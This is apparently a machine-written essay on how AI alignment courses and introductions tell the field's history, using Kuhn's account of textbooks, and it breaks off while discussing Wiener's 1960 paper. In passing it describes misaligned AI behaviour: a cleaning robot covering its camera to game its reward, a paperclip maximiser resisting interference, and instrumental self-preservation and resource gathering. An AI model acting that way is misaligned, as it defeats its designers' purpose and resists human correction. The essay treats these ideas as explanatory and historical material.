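# Origin stories and dropped ideas in the teaching of AI alignment

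## What did Kuhn say textbooks do to history, and how can the claim be tested on alignment courses?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good. It is part of AI safety, the wider field concerned with preventing harm from AI, including accidents, misuse and loss of control. Newcomers learn both subjects from textbooks, course syllabi, lecture slides and introductory surveys. These often contain an origin story, an account of who first saw the problem and how the field began.

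In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that the history in science textbooks is systematically wrong and that scientists benefit from the errors. He had physics and chemistry in mind. Alignment is a convenient field for testing the claim because it is young and a reader can compare its early texts with the courses that now summarise them.

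### What alignment researchers study

Much current teaching concerns language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and assign probabilities to the words, or pieces of words, that might come next. Developers build one by running a neural network over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Repeated prediction produces whole paragraphs. At this stage the model only continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions.

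To get useful answers, developers train the model further. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers use those comparisons to train a second model to predict human preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. The score only approximates what people want, so an answer that looks right but is wrong may score as well as a correct one. When a system meets the literal objective but defeats its purpose, researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking.

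An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. Given a goal, it chooses a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and uses the result to choose the next step. Many current agents are built around a language model, but long before these existed, writers on AI used "agent" for anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) lists unauthorised actions by agents, along with toxic speech and false statements, as harms that people in AI safety group under "the alignment problem".

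That grouping hides a good deal of disagreement. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three meanings of the term. The first is task reliability, in which a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want, and a model that invents facts is to that extent misaligned. The second, social judiciousness, concerns the effects of a system in its setting. For example, a recommender may maximise clicks as its owners wish and still polarise the public. The third, takeover avoidance, concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals against human interests and hide the fact until nobody could stop them. According to the paper, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people with this last worry, and other researchers then adopted it for their own purposes.

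The boundary of AI safety is also unsettled. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats alignment as a core part of the field but not the whole of it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, then presents evidence that people in the field often speak and act as if some such research did not count. In any history of the subject, the author's definition of alignment partly determines whose earlier work is included.

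### The invisibility of revolutions

Kuhn was a graduate student in theoretical physics when he became involved in a college course for non-scientists. The course exposed him to out-of-date science, which did not fit the picture of science his training had given him. In the book that followed, he described a cycle in mature sciences. Scientists in a field share a paradigm, Kuhn's word for the achievements that give a community its model problems and solutions, along with the theories and methods it takes for granted. Most of the time they do "normal science", solving puzzles inside the paradigm. When they repeatedly fail to solve some of these puzzles, they lose confidence in the paradigm, and a revolution replaces it with a new one.

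In Chapter XI, "The Invisibility of Revolutions", Kuhn explains why scientists and the public see science as growing steadily even though, on his theory, revolutions are common. He says both groups learn about science from textbooks, or from popular and philosophical books modelled on them. A textbook author sets out the problems, data and theory that the profession accepts at the time of writing, and can do this without accurately reporting how the profession came to accept them.

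Kuhn says that textbooks have to be rewritten after a scientific revolution because the problems, vocabulary and standards have changed. The writers hide the upheaval that made the new books necessary, so readers who did not live through it see only its result. They replace most of the earlier past with a little history, either in an introductory chapter or in "scattered references to the great heroes of an earlier age". Students come to feel that they have joined a long tradition that in fact never existed.

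Scientists of other centuries appear to have worked on today's problems, by today's rules, largely because textbook writers mention only the parts of older research that a student can easily read as steps towards the present theory. The layout of the books adds to this impression. To bring students up to date quickly, writers present each law, experiment and concept in turn, and readers infer that scientists found them in the same way, like bricks added one by one to a building.

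Kuhn's neatest example is a sentence in which Isaac Newton credited Galileo with discovering that gravity, as a constant force, makes a falling body's motion grow with the square of the time. The result follows in a few lines from Newton's own mechanics. Force equals mass times acceleration, *F = ma*, so a constant force gives a body a constant acceleration *a*. If the body starts from rest, after time *t* it has speed *at* and has covered the distance *s = ½at²*. Galileo had the last relation in the form of a ratio. For a body accelerating uniformly from rest, the distances covered in two periods are in the same ratio as the squares of the times. His theorem describes a motion without giving its cause. His discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces and does not include a uniform gravitational force.

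Newton credited Galileo with answering a question that, on Kuhn's reading, Galileo's framework did not allow him to ask. The mistake is hard to see because the formula is the same in both frameworks. Kuhn considered this a serious loss because he thought physics moved from Aristotle to Galileo, and from Galileo to Newton, far more through changes in the questions than through new observations.

Scientists can do the same to their own past. John Dalton, who gave chemistry its atomic theory, was a meteorologist puzzled by how water absorbs gases. To explain this, he needed the relative sizes and weights of particles, and he turned to chemistry to find them. He recognized the chemical problem his theory solved only when he had the solution, near the end of his creative work. Yet he left three incompatible accounts of how he reached the theory, and all of them make it appear that he cared from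 early on about the proportions in which elements combine. The accounts omit the effect of bringing a physicist's questions into chemistry. A founder's recollections are therefore weak evidence for how a field began, a caution that is particularly relevant to AI alignment because its founders are alive and writing.

Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with the concept of an element, and his *Sceptical Chymist* does contain a definition close to the modern one. But Boyle presented it as a paraphrase of a traditional idea, to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn regards the error as trivial in itself, but he objects to the lesson that students draw from it, that a concept is an object which one person invents on one occasion and later generations keep.

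Three well-chosen cases do not establish how textbooks in general present history, and in two of them the person who misremembers is a working scientist. Kuhn acknowledges this when he calls the cases only the beginnings of a reconstruction that textbook authors complete. Few scholars have followed up on the claim. Wilson (2017), in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, searched Google Scholar for works that cite Kuhn's book together with one of its phrases. He found 58 for the invisibility of revolutions and 8,020 for "normal science". Wilson also points out that Kuhn owed the emphasis on textbooks to Ludwik Fleck, whose little-known 1935 monograph Kuhn acknowledges in his preface.

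### Why scientists might be better off with a false history

In chapter XIII, Kuhn compares the training of scientists with that of other groups. Students of music or literature learn from the works of earlier artists. Students of philosophy, history and the social sciences use textbooks but also read original works, so they constantly meet rival answers that they must judge for themselves. A physics student relies on textbooks until the third or fourth year of graduate work. Kuhn does not call for more honest textbooks, and he asks why a physics student should read Newton or Einstein when a current textbook gives the content in a shorter and more exact form.

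Kuhn calls this education narrow and rigid, perhaps more so than any other outside orthodox theology, but also "immensely effective." It prepares people almost perfectly to solve puzzles inside the paradigm but poorly to find a fresh approach when the paradigm fails. He thinks a community can tolerate this weakness because newcomers usually supply the fresh approach and rigid expectations make failures easy to notice. On this view, a detailed record of old errors would give those errors a standing they no longer deserve.

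Kuhn writes that a revolution ends with one camp victorious. The victors naturally see the outcome as progress, and they are well placed to make sure that their students do too. The member of a mature science then resembles a character in George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which officials continually alter the records of the past to suit the present. Kuhn grants that the comparison is "not altogether inappropriate", since revolutions bring losses that scientists tend not to see. But he adds that if authority alone settled the dispute, and above all if it came from outside the profession, the result might be a revolution but not a scientific one. For a revolution to be scientific, a community of specialists who share standards for what solves a problem has to make the choice.

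The philosopher K. Brad Wray devotes a chapter to this comparison in *Kuhn's The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at 60* (2024), a volume he edited, and treats the comparison as a way to understand how one theory replaces another. In *How to create a discipline?*, an essay review of the volume, Virmajoki (2025) takes from that chapter the notion of "Orwellian history", in which members of a discipline keep rewriting its past and making older works invisible to support its current identity. In his introduction, Wray also points to Kuhn's suggestion that scientists' ignorance of their own history may be useful.

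Unlike the officials in Orwell's novel, who destroy old records, scientists leave theirs in the library and stop assigning them. This difference matters for alignment because a reader who doubts a textbook can still check the old records.

Virmajoki finds the same habit among historians of science, who in his view now pay little attention to Kuhn although his ideas reached them from many sources. The example suggests that Orwellian history is common, though Virmajoki does not believe that Kuhn was right about science. Many historians reject Kuhn's theory as simplistic, but someone can accept his description of textbooks without accepting the whole cycle of paradigms and revolutions.

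### Does alignment have a paradigm?

The rewriting Kuhn describes happens in fields that have a paradigm and have discarded an earlier one. People disagree about whether alignment has a paradigm or has ever discarded one.

Some writers assume that AI safety already has a paradigm. *Safety without alignment* (2023) calls alignment the "currently dominant paradigm" for safety and argues for a different one, based on an agent's own capacity for logical reasoning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) refers to an "AI Safety paradigm" with a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking. Both use the word more loosely than Kuhn did. For him a paradigm starts from an achievement that everyone in the field recognises, and a list of open problems is not yet one.

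Many alignment researchers, however, call their field pre-paradigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation from the agent-theory research group Dovetail, takes this to mean that researchers share no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, although they broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining. Jha and colleagues give reason to doubt even that agreement. For example, getting models to invent fewer facts is progress for anyone who wants reliable or socially harmless systems, but people who fear an AI takeover may object unless the work comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Such disagreement over what counts as progress resembles the competition between schools that Kuhn said comes before a field's first paradigm.

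The answer may also differ between parts of the field. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, already has a paradigm. He counts two waves of research within it and thinks the second has entered a crisis. Kuhn left room for such mixed cases. In his preface he calls his line between the periods before and after a paradigm "much too schematic", and he allows that each early school follows something much like a paradigm.

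Kuhn also thought that scientists make fast progress partly because they can choose problems they expect to solve, whereas engineers and doctors must take on what urgently needs solving. Alignment researchers are more like the engineers and doctors. They also cannot easily tell when they have succeeded, since their aim is that certain disasters never happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* notes that a success rate of 99.9 per cent would be excellent in most of AI, while in alignment the remaining 0.1 per cent could hide a catastrophe. If researchers cannot agree on which problems they have solved, they will find it hard to agree on which old ideas they can safely forget.

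Wray recounts that after 1962, economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists also asked whether their fields had paradigms and whether particular changes in them had been revolutions. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) claimed that AI, the parent field of alignment, had no paradigm, and used a textbook as evidence. It argued that in a mature science the later chapters depend clearly on the earlier ones, and that in the AI textbook they did not. That verdict is old, but a reader can still apply the test to an alignment course by asking whether week eight requires anything from week two.

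The obvious candidate for a revolution is the arrival of capable language models, after which much of the field's effort went into training and testing existing systems. Kuhn proposed that a shift in the literature researchers cite could indicate a revolution. A sharp change in course reading lists could be a similar sign in teaching, though it would not show whether the new work had proved better than the old or had simply drawn more students and money.

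If alignment is a mature science in Kuhn's sense, we would expect its courses to rely on digests and leave out abandoned proposals. If it is closer to philosophy or sociology, we would expect them to assign original texts and let students weigh rival positions. Kuhn held that people in every field are tempted to write history backwards, but that scientists give in to the temptation more than others do, because their results seem not to depend on history and their present position seems secure. Evidence that alignment courses rewrite history would therefore not be enough to confirm his claim.

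### Four checks and four fates

The claim comes down to four questions that anyone can put to a textbook or a syllabus.

1. Does the text cut off the past? The date of the earliest work it mentions is a poor guide. A lecturer who shows one quotation from 1960 and then jumps to 2014 has removed more history than one who starts in 2000 and follows the argument from there.
2. Does it make early figures work on today's problem? To find out, one has to read the original and ask what question its author was trying to answer. Galileo and Boyle both show that the words can match while the question differs.
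3. Does it give reasons for rejected ideas? It does if a student could afterwards state the objection and judge whether it succeeds. A remark that a proposal is "outdated" does not qualify.
4. Does it admit any break, a point at which researchers changed their questions or methods and gave something up?

The fourth question needs care because a lecturer can overstate either change or continuity. Wilson accuses Kuhn of telling half the story. Scientists do hide revolutions, but they also announce revolutions to hide how much they have kept. Antoine Lavoisier proclaimed his own "revolution in chemistry", and Max Planck defined "classical" physics to have something to contrast with his own claims. Wilson also cites the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, who in 1981 argued against the familiar story that Gregor Mendel founded genetics, was forgotten for over thirty years and was rediscovered in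 1900. Mendel was studying hybrids, as an alternative to evolution, and other students of hybrids cited him widely. Biologists in 1900 then used his results in a dispute of their own. An alignment lecturer who says that everything changed with language models may therefore be as misleading as one who describes smooth progress since 1950. Either claim can be tested by checking whether the earlier texts support it.

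Wilson also distinguishes the past scientists imagine for one another from the past they present to the public. Courses for future researchers mainly teach the first kind, and popular introductions mainly teach the second, so a simplification in a popular book is weaker evidence for Kuhn's claim than the same simplification in a graduate course.

Teachers can treat an idea that has lost its place in a field's main teaching in four ways. They may omit it, so that students never meet it under any name. They may rename it, so that students learn the idea but perhaps never hear of the people who first proposed it. They may keep it as an example of error, which is how most chemistry students meet phlogiston, the substance that chemists before Lavoisier thought burning bodies gave off. Or they may keep it as optional reading.

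Omission and renaming are the hardest to tell apart, since the old word disappears in both. The test is whether current courses teach something that addresses the same danger, recommends the same procedure or supplies the same argument. If they do, the idea has survived, but the people teaching it may not know where it came from. Resemblance alone also can't rule out independent reinvention. A word can also stay in use while the idea changes. Boyle's "element" stayed in chemistry books with almost the same definition, while chemists changed what they did with it. Different courses may also treat the same idea differently, and a syllabus shows only what its author chose to assign, seldom why.

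## Who founded AI safety, according to the introductions?

Authors who introduce newcomers to AI safety disagree about where the field began. Some start in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky set up an institute, and others in 2016, when a group of machine-learning researchers published a list of problems. Several combine the two into one story. A few go further back, to the engineers who made aircraft and medicines safer. These authors rarely dispute the dates, but they pick different events because they mean different things by AI safety.

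### From speculation to discipline

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) gives a long history of "AI existential safety", the attempt to keep AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. In its account, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and later writers speculated before 2000 about machines more intelligent than people, with no formal theory or observations to support their ideas. The 2000s brought a "paradigm shift" towards rigorous reasoning. After 2014, the field gained money, researchers and experiments, and matured from "pure speculation" into a "rigorous, academic discipline".

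Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom dominate the middle period. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Much of the discussion took place in online communities that formed in the same years.

The Singularity Institute originally wanted to build advanced AI. Yudkowsky expected the first AI that could improve itself to gain almost unlimited physical power. He thought people could control it if they made it "Friendly", meaning benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later stopped trying to build advanced AI and turned to its dangers. Burden and colleagues acknowledge this change, which is the kind of break that Kuhn says textbook writers hide. They say its date is unclear and report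 that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

AI safety writing in the 2000s got its rigour from decision theory. Writers modelled an advanced AI as an agent that gives every outcome *o* a number, its utility *U(o)*, and picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of *P(o | a) × U(o)* over all outcomes. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it resists interference because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

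Limiting the order to a million paperclips does not obviously help. Suppose the machine assigns utility 1 to having made a million and 0 to anything else. It can never be completely certain of its count, so counting again always raises the expected utility a little, and the goal gives it no reason to stop. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro generalised the point about interference, arguing that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence".

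Burden and colleagues also explain why people came to doubt parts of this picture. Paul Christiano argued that a sudden leap to superintelligence was unlikely because slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might consist of many limited services rather than a single general agent. Ben Garfinkel objected to arguments that most possible designs would be dangerous, because the proportion of dangerous designs is little guide to which ones people will choose. For example, most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane leave at least one open, but engineers build planes with all of them closed.

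The chapter replies that disaster could also come gradually, so the argument does not depend on the leap, and that the argument remains plausible despite the other objections. The chapter gives students enough to restate these objections and judge the replies, which is more than Kuhn expected of a science textbook.

The causal claims are weaker. Midway through, the chapter says the publicity around Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding. In the conclusion, it says progress has exploded "in no small part" because of the book and the advances in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Between the two passages, the chapter gives no figures that would separate the book's effect from that of deep learning, which took off in 2012 and was drawing people and money into AI anyway.

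Burden and colleagues treat the early speculations as the beginnings of the alignment problem, and so present older writers as starting on today's task. They mention neither the mathematician Norbert Wiener nor the 2016 paper that other authors start with.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of real AI systems. Its running example, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats, is a household cleaning robot. If the robot learns by trial and error, collecting points from a reward function (a rule that scores what it does), five things can go wrong.

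1. Side effects. A robot that earns points only for clean floors may knock over a vase that stands in its way. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that a complicated environment contains so many kinds of "vases" that designers are unlikely to write a penalty for every one.
2. Reward hacking. If the robot earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt, it can cover the camera.
3. Scalable supervision, which later authors usually call scalable oversight. The owner can tell a clean house from a dirty one but cannot inspect every room after every wipe, so the robot has to learn from occasional checks.
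4. Safe exploration. While trying out faster ways to mop, the robot must not push the mop into an electrical outlet.
5. Distributional shift. A robot that learned its job in one kind of building may behave badly in another.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by cause. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Supervision is a problem when the right objective is impractical to evaluate often. Safe exploration and distributional shift arise from the learning process. None of the five requires superintelligence, and a graduate student can work on any of them with a simulated robot.

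Hendrycks and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, revised the list after much larger models arrived. They name four areas: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying hazards (monitoring), steering systems (alignment) and reducing the hazards of deployment (systemic safety). They acknowledge that some of the problems, such as robustness, are old, but say that modern systems call for new approaches. They also define the field as machine-learning research that makes adoption of the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are rare but very large harms.

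Both papers are research agendas, and it was mainly later authors who treated the first as the field's starting point. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls it a "landmark paper". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda. These descriptions of its influence are fair, but a student whose history of the field starts in 2016 will not learn that people had already been arguing about misdirected AI goals for fifteen years.

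Some of the praise also misdescribes the paper's subject, much as Newton misread Galileo. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* defines AI safety as concern with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, and lists the five problems as what the field studies. Amodei and colleagues had asked about accidents in real machine-learning systems. This reading has some basis, because they ended with a discussion of future applications, but it treats their closing topic as their main one.

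### Philosophers first, engineers second

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller reconcile the two beginnings by putting them in order. They say that AI safety originated with philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that *Concrete Problems* then turned the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. They match the paper's problems to those worries, pairing side effects with Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

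This account may be right, but it rests on the similarity of the ideas, which alone cannot show where the 2016 paper's problems came from. Someone training a robot by trial and error could run into reward hacking without having read a philosopher. Christiano's work gives the link some support. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and, two or three years later, wrote essays on how humanity might lose control to AI, so at least one of the paper's six authors took part in both discussions. Drafts, letters or interviews from 2016 would be better evidence.

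Shorter versions of the joined story drop people. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie writes in one sentence that Bostrom first set out alignment as a preventive agenda separate from building more capable AI, in works of 2011 and 2014, and that Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark developed it in 2015, followed by Amodei and colleagues. The sentence omits Yudkowsky, although his long treatise on how to build a Friendly AI dates from 2001. Navaie could reasonably reply that the Singularity Institute then still hoped to build the AI itself, so its agenda was not separate from capability, but a reader of the sentence would not know that the omission needed defending.

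In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace both AI safety and AI ethics to the ethics of technology, the social study of science, and safety engineering, and say that both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s. They trace AI safety in particular to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But they also report that AI safety has recently expanded, in response to critics, to include system safety, which is a branch of safety engineering. If safety engineering was one of the field's origins, it is odd that the field had to add it in the 2020s. The early connection may have been only a resemblance, or researchers may have lost it and later recovered it.

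Bo and colleagues do not say whether safety engineering was a precursor of AI safety, meaning earlier work with similar ideas, or an ancestor, meaning work that demonstrably influenced those who came later.

### Aircraft, medicines and 383 papers

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) presents AI safety as the latest part of a long engineering history. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that each major technology has produced its own safety research, from aircraft to pharmaceuticals, then computer networks, and now AI. They think the recent focus on human extinction has overshadowed decades of work on making systems reliable.

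To support this, they ran a systematic review, a literature search with rules fixed in advance. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, from design to removal. They had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates, and found another 117 by following references from eleven influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383, about one in seven.

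They sorted these papers by the risk each addressed. The largest of eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors and unusual cases in data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on machines that modify themselves, resist correction or threaten humanity's existence. Around a tenth of all the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them in practice.

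The review shows that much published safety research does not depend on predictions about superintelligence. The exact share is harder to estimate because the search rules affect it. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if it tolerates bad data, so a search for that word will bring in many papers on noise and outliers. Including only papers whose authors give safety as a motive reduces this problem but does not remove it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which they acknowledge are central places of discussion for some communities. Much of the story told by Burden and colleagues happened on those forums, so the review cannot show that it was marginal.

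The review is even weaker as history. It says that AI safety research "mirrors" control theory, reliability engineering and aviation safety, and calls it an organic evolution of the older practice. It shows that the fields are similar, but it does not trace a method from an aviation engineer to an AI researcher who learned it from that source. Its chart of publications starts in 2015 and rises from 2016, which fits equally well with dating the field from *Concrete Problems*.

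Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the people in AI safety rather than the papers. They described an "epistemic community", a network of people who share the field's assumptions and decide what counts as knowledge in it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the team's finding that practitioners generally want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. Bo and colleagues cite the team among critics who say that the field's ties to a few movements made its members think alike and excluded outsiders. These movements include effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight.

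Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also cite this study when describing how commonly people treat extinction as the field's defining concern, and they offer their 383 papers as evidence that the field is broader. The two findings are compatible, because an engineer who publishes on noisy data may never have called the work AI safety or met anyone who does, and would appear in the review but not in a study of the community.

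### How to leave out an institute

The choice of which events to include can by itself change who appears to have founded a field. For example, a chronology of AI safety could start with Wiener's warning in 1949 that learning machines might act against our wishes. In 1988 Blay Whitby publishes a book arguing that AI should be developed in ethical and socially responsible ways. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, studies the long-term effects of AI. It doubts the more radical predictions but asks for more research on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave. In 2011 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduces the term "AI safety engineering" at a conference and lists past failures of AI systems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* follows in 2014.

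All of this happened, and one popular online chronology follows nearly the same sequence. It never mentions Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute, so Bostrom arrives at the end of a line of professors and learned societies, and his book looks like the next step in an academic conversation. A second chronology could replace Whitby, the panel and Yampolskiy with the Singularity Institute in 2000, Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI, and Bostrom's own institute in 2005. The same book would then look like the product of a small circle outside computer science, even though the dates in both chronologies are correct.

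The institutes' founding, the panel and the publications are all on record. Influence is much harder to establish, and each chronology implies it only through the order of events. A historian defending the academic version would have to show that Bostrom or his readers drew on Whitby or the panel. The rival version has somewhat better support, since Burden and colleagues describe Bostrom extending Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote on the same problems in the same years.

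### A textbook without founders

Some introductions have no founding story. One is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a university textbook of more than five hundred pages by Hendrycks. He directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and was the lead author of *Unsolved Problems*. One section of the textbook follows AI from early computing through its "winters", when interest collapsed, to the revival under deep learning. Another gives a timeline of neural-network designs, but no section covers the history of AI safety.

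The index has entries for Turing, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov and the sociologist of accidents Charles Perrow, but none for Wiener, Good, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The index is only a rough guide, since Bostrom does appear in the list of references. But one passage shows how an idea can lose its attribution in a book of this kind. Hendrycks explains that an AI might protect itself simply because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. He illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch the coffee. Burden and colleagues credit the idea to Omohundro and Bostrom, but Hendrycks names neither in the passage. Students learn the argument well from a convenient example, but could easily conclude that Russell thought of it.

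Hendrycks says in the introduction to his book that he wants to consolidate scattered knowledge and replace people's unstated assumptions with explicit, "time-tested" models from engineering, economics, biology and other fields. The book's authority comes from those older fields, so it doesn't need founders. A course that followed its table of contents would teach students how AI developed, but not who first worried about it.

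*AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey by Ji and colleagues, defines its subject by its present aims of robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Ji and colleagues divide the work into "forward alignment", training systems to behave as intended, and "backward alignment", checking whether they do and governing them accordingly. They say explicitly that this picture of the field is a choice, which textbook writers rarely do. They also intend to keep updating the survey as the field develops. Kuhn's textbook writers replaced their books after a revolution, but when a survey is revised continually, an old agenda can disappear gradually, with no new edition to draw attention to the loss.

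### Who gains standing

Such choices matter outside the classroom because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, the boundary of a discipline affects what its researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts governments and journalists consult. An author who names the founders helps to draw that boundary.

If the field began with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, then the people who have thought longest about superintelligence are its senior members. Burden and colleagues end their history with an appeal for more of this work. A history that starts in 2016 favours machine-learning researchers, who can treat the earlier arguments as background. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would include safety engineers and people who study present-day systems, and they say they hope a broader picture will attract more participants and funding. These interests don't prove that any of the histories is wrong, since an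 author can benefit from a true one, but readers can use them to decide which omissions to look for.

Even the engineering version excludes some people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that defining AI safety by the methods of safety engineering would leave out much theoretical work on superintelligence, philosophical studies of what alignment means, and proposals to license models by the computing power used in training. They prefer their own broader definition, which does not require work to use particular methods or come from a particular tradition.

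Researchers on bias and fairness get the least credit in the story of philosophers and engineers, because people who tell it usually give AI ethics a separate history. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in safety and ethics also mostly work apart. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and mapped their co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field. That figure depends partly on the keywords, which Roytburg and Miller chose by hand. It cannot show that separate histories caused the division, but students in each field probably hear only that field's history.

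### Was "AI safety" a respectable name for the fear of extinction?

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they did this to make their concern look legitimate, by including matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example.

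Part of this is easy to support. The definition of accidents in *Concrete Problems* covers a crashing car as well as a runaway superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a charity known for its concern with extreme risks, used similarly broad language in 2015 when it gave $6.5 million for research on keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic meaning of "AI safety" is as old as the phrase, which would fit Krueger's account of who was using it. But their evidence is thin, since they cite only an undated passage in which MIRI explains why the research is needed. Yampolskiy had also spoken of "AI safety engineering" in 2011 while listing ordinary failures, so the broad sense was available before anyone could have adopted it for effect in 2015.

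Krueger presents his account of the motive as his own view and cites no letter, memo or recollection from the people who chose the words. Authors who simply thought that accidents in ordinary systems deserved study would have written the same definition. Krueger was close to these events, so his testimony is useful, but Dalton misremembered even his own discovery. Workshop proposals and grant applications from 2014 to 2016, or interviews with the six authors, might settle the question.

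Krueger is a more reliable source on what happened next, because he watched it. Researchers with no particular interest in extinction began to call their work AI safety, including Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the institute. People who did fear extinction then promoted a narrower term, "AI existential safety", so that their subject would have its own name again. Burden and colleagues used that term in 2023 to define the field whose history they were writing. Meanwhile, "alignment" and "safety" had swapped connotations. Krueger recalls a researcher telling him recently that they only did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and he suspects that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

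## Were Wiener, Turing and Good ancestors of the field or only precursors?

Histories of AI alignment that look back before 2000 often quote one of three mathematicians: Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Between 1949 and 1970 each of them warned that people might lose control of intelligent machines, which makes all three precursors of the field. Calling one of them an ancestor requires evidence that the people who built the field in the 2000s learned something from him, even indirectly. That evidence is strong for one of Good's ideas but thin for Turing. The field seems to have adopted Wiener only after others had worked out similar ideas without him.

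### Wiener before 1960

Wiener taught mathematics at MIT and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In 1949, a year after his book *Cybernetics* appeared, an editor at the *New York Times* asked him to describe the coming machine age. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor rejected two drafts, then asked for another copy of the first, hoping to combine the two. Wiener declined, and the essay went into an archive.

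About six decades later the newspaper printed extracts, and Vice quoted the passage that chronologies of AI safety now often cite. Wiener wrote that if we make machines that learn, any independence we give them also brings "possible defiance of our wishes". A chronology that opens with this remark starts with words that hardly anyone could have read before Yudkowsky and Bostrom founded their institutes.

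Wiener published similar thoughts at the time, but he gave much of his attention to employment. In the unpublished essay, he predicted factories with almost no employees and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". In 1950, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he told general readers to expect a sudden and final end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He thought farm workers had some protection, because crops, ground and weather vary too much for machines. Towards the end of the book, he wrote that a machine able to learn need not decide as its makers would have.

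### Checkers, war and bottles

Modern authors usually quote a later text, Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which he adapted from a lecture for the journal *Science*. He wanted to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

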